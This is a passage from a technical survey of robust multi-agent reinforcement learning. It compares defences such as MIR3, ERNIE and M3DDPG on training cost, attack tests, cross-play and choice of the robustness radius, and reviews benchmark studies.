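The settings in these tests suggest that M3DDPG's main problem was weak protection. Its perturbations were only 0.003 in StarCraft and 0.001 in the robot task. These were the largest values that still let the agents learn, because larger ones left the critic unable to evaluate the state. With perturbations this small, M3DDPG was close to ordinary MADDPG. It was also designed for continuous actions, so in StarCraft the researchers had to perturb action probabilities instead.

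The researchers also describe ERNIE as treating every agent as an adversary, but its main penalty perturbs an agent's observations and does not model that agent's teammates as hostile. The loss of focused fire could mean that the agents had become too cautious to rely on each other, or simply that the attack had disrupted their coordination.

MIR3 can also fail if its penalty weight is too high. In the battle of four marines against three, a weight of up to $5\times10^{-4}$ improved robustness and slightly improved cooperation. Above that value, both collapsed because the agents could no longer use their histories. The researchers then chose $5\times10^{-4}$, the highest weight that still helped, for MADDPG in StarCraft. They used $10^{-4}$ with QMIX and $5\times10^{-5}$ for the robots, so the weight needs tuning for each setting.

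This tuning may be easier than it is for M3DDPG. Cooperation and robustness collapsed together, so one could increase the penalty until normal performance began to fall, without training adversaries. The paper reports this test for only one task, so it is unclear whether the two always collapse together.

### Training time

Without an adversary, MIR3 adds little to the cost of training. These are the paper's measurements for methods built on MADDPG, in seconds per epoch:

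| Method | StarCraft | Relative to MADDPG | Ten robots | Relative to MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MIR3 | 0.31 | 1.11 | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| ERNIE | 0.40 | 1.43 | 1.57 | 2.57 |
| M3DDPG | 0.41 | 1.46 | 2.16 | 3.54 |
| ROM-Q | 0.42 | 1.50 | 2.43 | 3.98 |
| ROMAX | 0.48 | 1.71 | 2.82 | 4.62 |

The StarCraft times varied by more than 0.1 seconds, so the differences there are uncertain. With ten robots, MIR3 took about as long as MADDPG, and the gaps between MIR3 and the rival methods were much larger than the variation.

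ROMAX was the slowest method in both tasks, so its extra cost is not always small.

In Bukharin and colleagues' own timings, ERNIE was also slower than MADDPG but faster than M3DDPG. In cooperative navigation with three agents, 50 episodes took 1.13 seconds with MADDPG, 1.83 with ERNIE (1.6 times as long) and 3.25 with M3DDPG (2.9 times as long).

### When an explicit adversary may do better

The MIR3 paper acknowledges that its method may be less effective than max-min training when a task has only one or a few threat scenarios. If a designer knows that only one particular robot is likely to fail, an adversary can simulate that failure thoroughly during training, and the other robots can learn a specific response while still relying on each other. MIR3 instead makes every agent depend less on its whole history, regardless of which agent is likely to fail.

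Independent replications of either method are hard to find. The StarCraft and robot comparisons are an outside test of ERNIE, which did worse than MIR3 against trained attackers, but researchers with a competing method ran them. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes an adversarial method, lists regularisation as a common approach to robustness.

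*Mutual-Information Regularized Multi-Agent Policy Iteration* (Wang, Ye and Lu, 2023) also adds mutual information to the reward, to stop agents from relying too heavily on information about their team. The method is meant to prepare agents for teams whose membership changes, so the paper supports the general idea of mutual-information regularisation but does not test MIR3's claims about compromised teammates.

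## How robustness and its cost are measured

Most comparisons so far come from researchers testing their own methods, each with different tasks, attackers and settings. A fair test of the trade-off between robustness and nominal performance needs to measure return without an attack, return against an attacker trained on the finished policy, and return with unfamiliar partners. It also needs to plot how the first two change as the radius grows.

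### A new attacker for each policy

Testers measure nominal performance by freezing the policy and averaging its return over many episodes with no adversary. Worst-case performance is harder to measure because nobody knows the worst attack. Each attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case return. If three attackers reduce a team's return to 60, 45 and 58, its worst case is 45 or lower.

The attackers need to learn against the frozen policy, because a policy can learn to beat the attackers it trained with and still lose to others. In Go, for example, an adversary program found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, by luring it into mishandling a ring of stones. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack to its training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the adversary then lost all 50 games against one version of the updated program.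 After further training against the new defence, the adversary won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo was searching more deeply.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found the same pattern with later versions. Retraining one adversary raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence. They also put KataGo through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The final version usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a newly trained adversary won 81% of its games against it.

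Tseng and colleagues also measure robustness by the computing power needed to train a successful attacker. This measure is useful because a policy that withstands a briefly trained attacker may lose to one trained for longer. Testing teams this way takes a lot of computing power. For example, attacking each agent of a four-agent team separately, with five training seeds, requires training 20 attackers for each method and task.

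### Unfamiliar partners

Cross-play measures how well agents cooperate with partners from other training runs. Suppose a researcher trains the same two-player algorithm $S$ times, and let $J(\pi_i^1,\pi_j^2)$ be the return when the first player comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$. The average self-play and cross-play scores are

$$\overline{\mathrm{SP}}=\frac1S\sum_i J(\pi_i^1,\pi_i^2),\qquad \overline{\mathrm{XP}}=\frac1{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}J(\pi_i^1,\pi_j^2).$$

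A large gap between them means that the agents rely on habits they developed with their own training partners.

Partners trained in other runs of the same algorithm may still behave like the agents being tested. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) therefore also pairs its agents with people and with partners trained by other algorithms. Sun and colleagues similarly included opponents trained by rival methods in their cross-play tests of ROMAX.

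In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences in programming matter too. They trained 22 versions of a cooperative algorithm called Other-Play, with eight seeds each, and kept the 11 that played well with their own partners. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the uncertainty. The result covers one algorithm in one game and does not show that partners from other algorithms are unnecessary.

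Cross-play also needs enough seeds, because a few weak runs can dominate the average. In one version, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents, and those three take part in 18 of the 28 possible pairings. Many pairings also share a run, so treating them as independent makes the average look more precise than it is. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each seed in only one pairing per version when they calculate the uncertainty.

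### The trade-off curve

Suppose researchers train an old method at five radii and compare it with two new methods, X and Y. They test every policy against new attackers of the same strength. The figures in this table are invented:

| Policy | Return without attack | Return under attack | Share of return kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, radius 0 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Old method, radius 0.1 | 92 | 55 | 60% |
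| Old method, radius 0.2 | 80 | 65 | 81% |
| Old method, radius 0.3 | 70 | 67 | 96% |
| Old method, radius 0.4 | 60 | 58 | 97% |
| Method X | 80 | 65 | 81% |
| Method Y | 92 | 65 | 71% |

A paper that includes results for the old method only at radius 0.1 could report that X and Y both raise the return under attack from 55 to 65. But the old method does as well as X at radius 0.2, so X only moves along the old method's curve. Y is a real improvement because it gains 10 points under attack without lowering nominal return.

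The share of return kept under attack is even more misleading. It ranks X above Y, although Y earns the same return under attack and a higher return without one. It ranks the old method at radius 0.4 highest, although radius 0.3 gives a higher return both with and without an attack. If the two tests cover the plausible conditions, the policy at radius 0.4 is overly conservative.

The test attack must have the same strength at every point on the curve. If its strength grew with the training radius, each policy would face a different test, and the returns under attack would not be comparable.

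### Results that look better or worse than they are

A weak attacker makes a policy look robust. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, some versions of KataGo held up well against the adversaries trained to beat them, but the last adversary beat every version. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had become stuck on poor strategies. Running several attackers from different starting points reduces the risk that they all get stuck.

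A poor policy can also look robust because its score is already low and has little room to fall. In Guo and colleagues' tests, a team of six predators trained with MADDPG scored only 33.7 without an attack and 33.5 with three members under attack, a drop of 0.5%. A team trained with FACMAC, another actor-critic method, dropped 4.8% but still scored 296.6.

Some tasks become impossible when one agent is compromised, so every method fails and the scores don't separate good defences from bad ones. For this reason, the MIR3 paper gives its StarCraft teams extra units. Another check is to train a team that knows which agent is compromised, as the EIR-MAPPO paper does. If even this team fails, the task is unsuitable for comparing defences.

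Poorly tuned baselines are harder to spot. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained the defence ERNIE with its default settings and then with settings they had tuned on unprotected algorithms. The tuned settings improved its robustness by an average of 65.83% and its performance without disturbances by 89.43%. A new method could therefore beat ERNIE at its default settings by a wide margin and still be no better than a well-tuned version.

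*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* both propose new defences and run ERNIE from its official code. Using the official code reduces the risk of programming errors, but the right settings may still differ between tasks.

### Choosing the radius

Researchers most often choose the radius by grid search, training a policy at each of several radii and keeping the radius whose policy does best in a test. The grid has to include radii that are too large. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) tried 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on a pole-balancing task. When noise disturbed the actions, returns were about 60% to 160% higher at 0.6 than at 0.2. The paper recommends a range of about 0.4 to 0.6, but 0.6 was the largest radius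 in this test, so we cannot tell where a larger one would start to do harm.

A researcher needs separate groups of partners and attackers for training, for choosing the radius and for the final test. Otherwise the radius may suit only the ones used to choose it. In Villin and colleagues' cooking game, for example, results with the training partners would have poorly predicted results with new ones.

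Another approach is to estimate how large the errors are likely to be. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius near a high quantile of the forecast error. If $e$ is the error and $\rho$ the radius, the method learns $\rho$ by minimising

$$\ell_\tau(e,\rho)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(e-\rho)&\text{if } e>\rho,\\(1-\tau)\,(\rho-e)&\text{if } e\le\rho.\end{cases}$$

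With $\tau=0.95$, the loss for a radius that is too small is 19 times the loss for one that is too large by the same amount, so the resulting radius covers about 95% of errors. For a predator, the error could be the distance between the prey's predicted and actual moves.

This radius may still be too large for minimax training, which assumes a harmful error at every step, whereas real errors are usually smaller and often harmless. It may also become outdated, because the prey changes its behaviour when the predator does.

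A third approach checks whether the robust value holds on new data. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) counts how often the average loss on a validation batch stays within the robust objective. If no radius on the grid reaches the target frequency, the method doubles the largest one until it meets the target or reaches a set maximum. *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) also uses held-out data to reach a chosen level of coverage. The same check could use held-out partners, so that a team with a robust value of 50 should earn at least 50 with, say, 95% of them. But a team can also pass because its robust value is very low, so the check can detect a radius that is too small but not one that is too large.

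*Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) measures the cost of robustness in a portfolio problem with 50 months of returns. It repeatedly resamples the data to estimate the mean and variance of the outcome at each radius of the uncertainty set. An investor can then choose a point on the resulting curve, instead of a radius that meets a standard confidence level regardless of its effect on the mean and variance.

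A radius that works on one task may fail on another because the disturbances differ in size. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a simulated hopping robot with radii from 1 to 50. A small radius was enough when the test noise was 0.05, but when it was 0.2, a radius of 1 did poorly and a radius of 20 or 50 restored performance.

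The length of the task also matters, as we saw with the stag hunt and the thirty-step plan. A radius is a distance, so its meaning depends on the units of the actions or observations.

### M3DDPG and other defences under attack

Guo and colleagues' evaluation from October 2025 is useful because they were proposing an attack and had no defence of their own to promote. Besides M3DDPG, they tested two methods that train agents against false observations. ATLA alternates between training the agent and training an attacker. PAAD's attacker first chooses a harmful action and then looks for an observation that would make the agent take it. These are the average rewards with three predators under attack:

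| Team | Defence | No attack | Under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators, MADDPG | none | 134.6 | 127.3 | 5.4% |
| Three predators, MADDPG | M3DDPG | 136.3 | 127.4 | 6.6% |
| Three predators, MADDPG | PAAD | 140.4 | 130.7 | 6.9% |
| Three predators, MADDPG | ATLA | 122.3 | 113.8 | 7.0% |
| Six predators, FACMAC | none | 311.6 | 296.6 | 4.8% |
| Six predators, FACMAC | PAAD | 314.4 | 299.3 | 4.8% |
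| Six predators, FACMAC | ATLA | 316.3 | 306.2 | 3.2% |

All three defences increased the percentage of reward that the smaller team lost, but the reward that remained was unchanged with M3DDPG, slightly higher with PAAD and lower with ATLA. ATLA did best in the larger team by both measures.

Each figure is an average over 2,500 episodes. If the episodes are independent, chance would typically shift the smaller team's averages by about 1.4 and the larger team's by about 2. PAAD's lead of 3.4 under attack in the smaller team is therefore uncertain, while ATLA's lead of 9.6 in the larger team is harder to attribute to chance variation between episodes. Another training run might still give a different ranking.

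These results show little about how much normal reward policies lose when they are made robust, because Guo and colleagues kept only defended models whose normal reward was comparable to or higher than that of the undefended ones (though the smaller ATLA team's was 9% lower). This rule would exclude a very cautious policy before testing. The attack also used gradients within a small fixed limit instead of a newly trained adversary, so a stronger attacker could do more damage.

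### Does robustness carry over?

Li, Mao and colleagues ran a much larger study. They trained three algorithms without a built-in defence (MADDPG, MAPPO and the related HAPPO) on 18 tasks involving robotic hands, drone swarms, traffic and power grids. They changed one training setting at a time, which gave 34 configurations, and trained each configuration on every task with five seeds, producing 3,060 teams. They tested each team in 27 ways, for a total of 82,620 experiments, which took about 230,000 GPU hours.

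One of the 27 tests had no disturbance. Thirteen measured robustness, the return during a disturbance, and thirteen measured resilience, the return after the disturbance had ended and left the team in an unusual state. The disturbances were:

- **False observations:** random noise, a step-by-step attack or a trained attacker, each applied either weakly to all agents or more strongly to one.
- **Altered actions:** the same six combinations, with random actions in place of noise.
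- **A changed environment:** 50 random variations in properties such as mass or speed, of which the researchers reported the worst result.

Teams that performed well without disturbances also tended to withstand mild ones, but this link weakened as disturbances became more severe. MADDPG was more robust to altered actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to false observations. Li, Mao and colleagues suggest that MADDPG benefits from the noise it adds to its actions throughout training.

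Robustness did not reliably carry over from one kind of disturbance to another. A team's results under one kind of false observation were more closely related to its results under another kind than to its results under altered actions. Robustness to a weak disturbance of all agents also poorly predicted robustness to a strong disturbance of one. The researchers think this explains why M3DDPG can fail when one agent deviates a lot, although they did not test M3DDPG.

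The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the main test's degrees of freedom correspond to 156 data points, which suggests that the test included every pair twice. The result for one agent versus all agents was barely significant, and probably would not have been if each pair had been included once.

Tuning the training settings improved performance without disturbances by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. In half of the tasks, these settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. A higher learning rate for the critic than for the actor usually helped, while sharing one network among all agents often hurt. However, the researchers used the same three scores to choose the best settings for each task, to decide when to stop training and to report the results, so the gains would probably be smaller in a separate test.

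The study tested only one specialised defence, ERNIE, and did not include ERNIE's radius among the 15 settings it varied. It therefore shows how much a team's response can vary between disturbances, but not how much minimax training reduces nominal return. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) could help with such comparisons because it offers over 60 tasks, some of them multi-agent, with disturbances to observations, actions, rewards and dynamics.

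*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust single-agent methods with six standard ones on the same 220 disturbances, using five training seeds. On a scale set by two reference returns for each task, the robust methods scored on average 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the most severe.

In these tests, some methods also protected against disturbances they weren't designed for. A version of ATLA designed for false observations was the best online method (one that learns by interacting with its environment) against both false observations and altered actions. A method trained with varied physics did best against both changed dynamics and delayed actions. But a method's intended purpose did not reliably predict where it would do best. When Chen and colleagues combined several kinds of disturbance, the two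 strongest methods they tested fell below half their normal scores.
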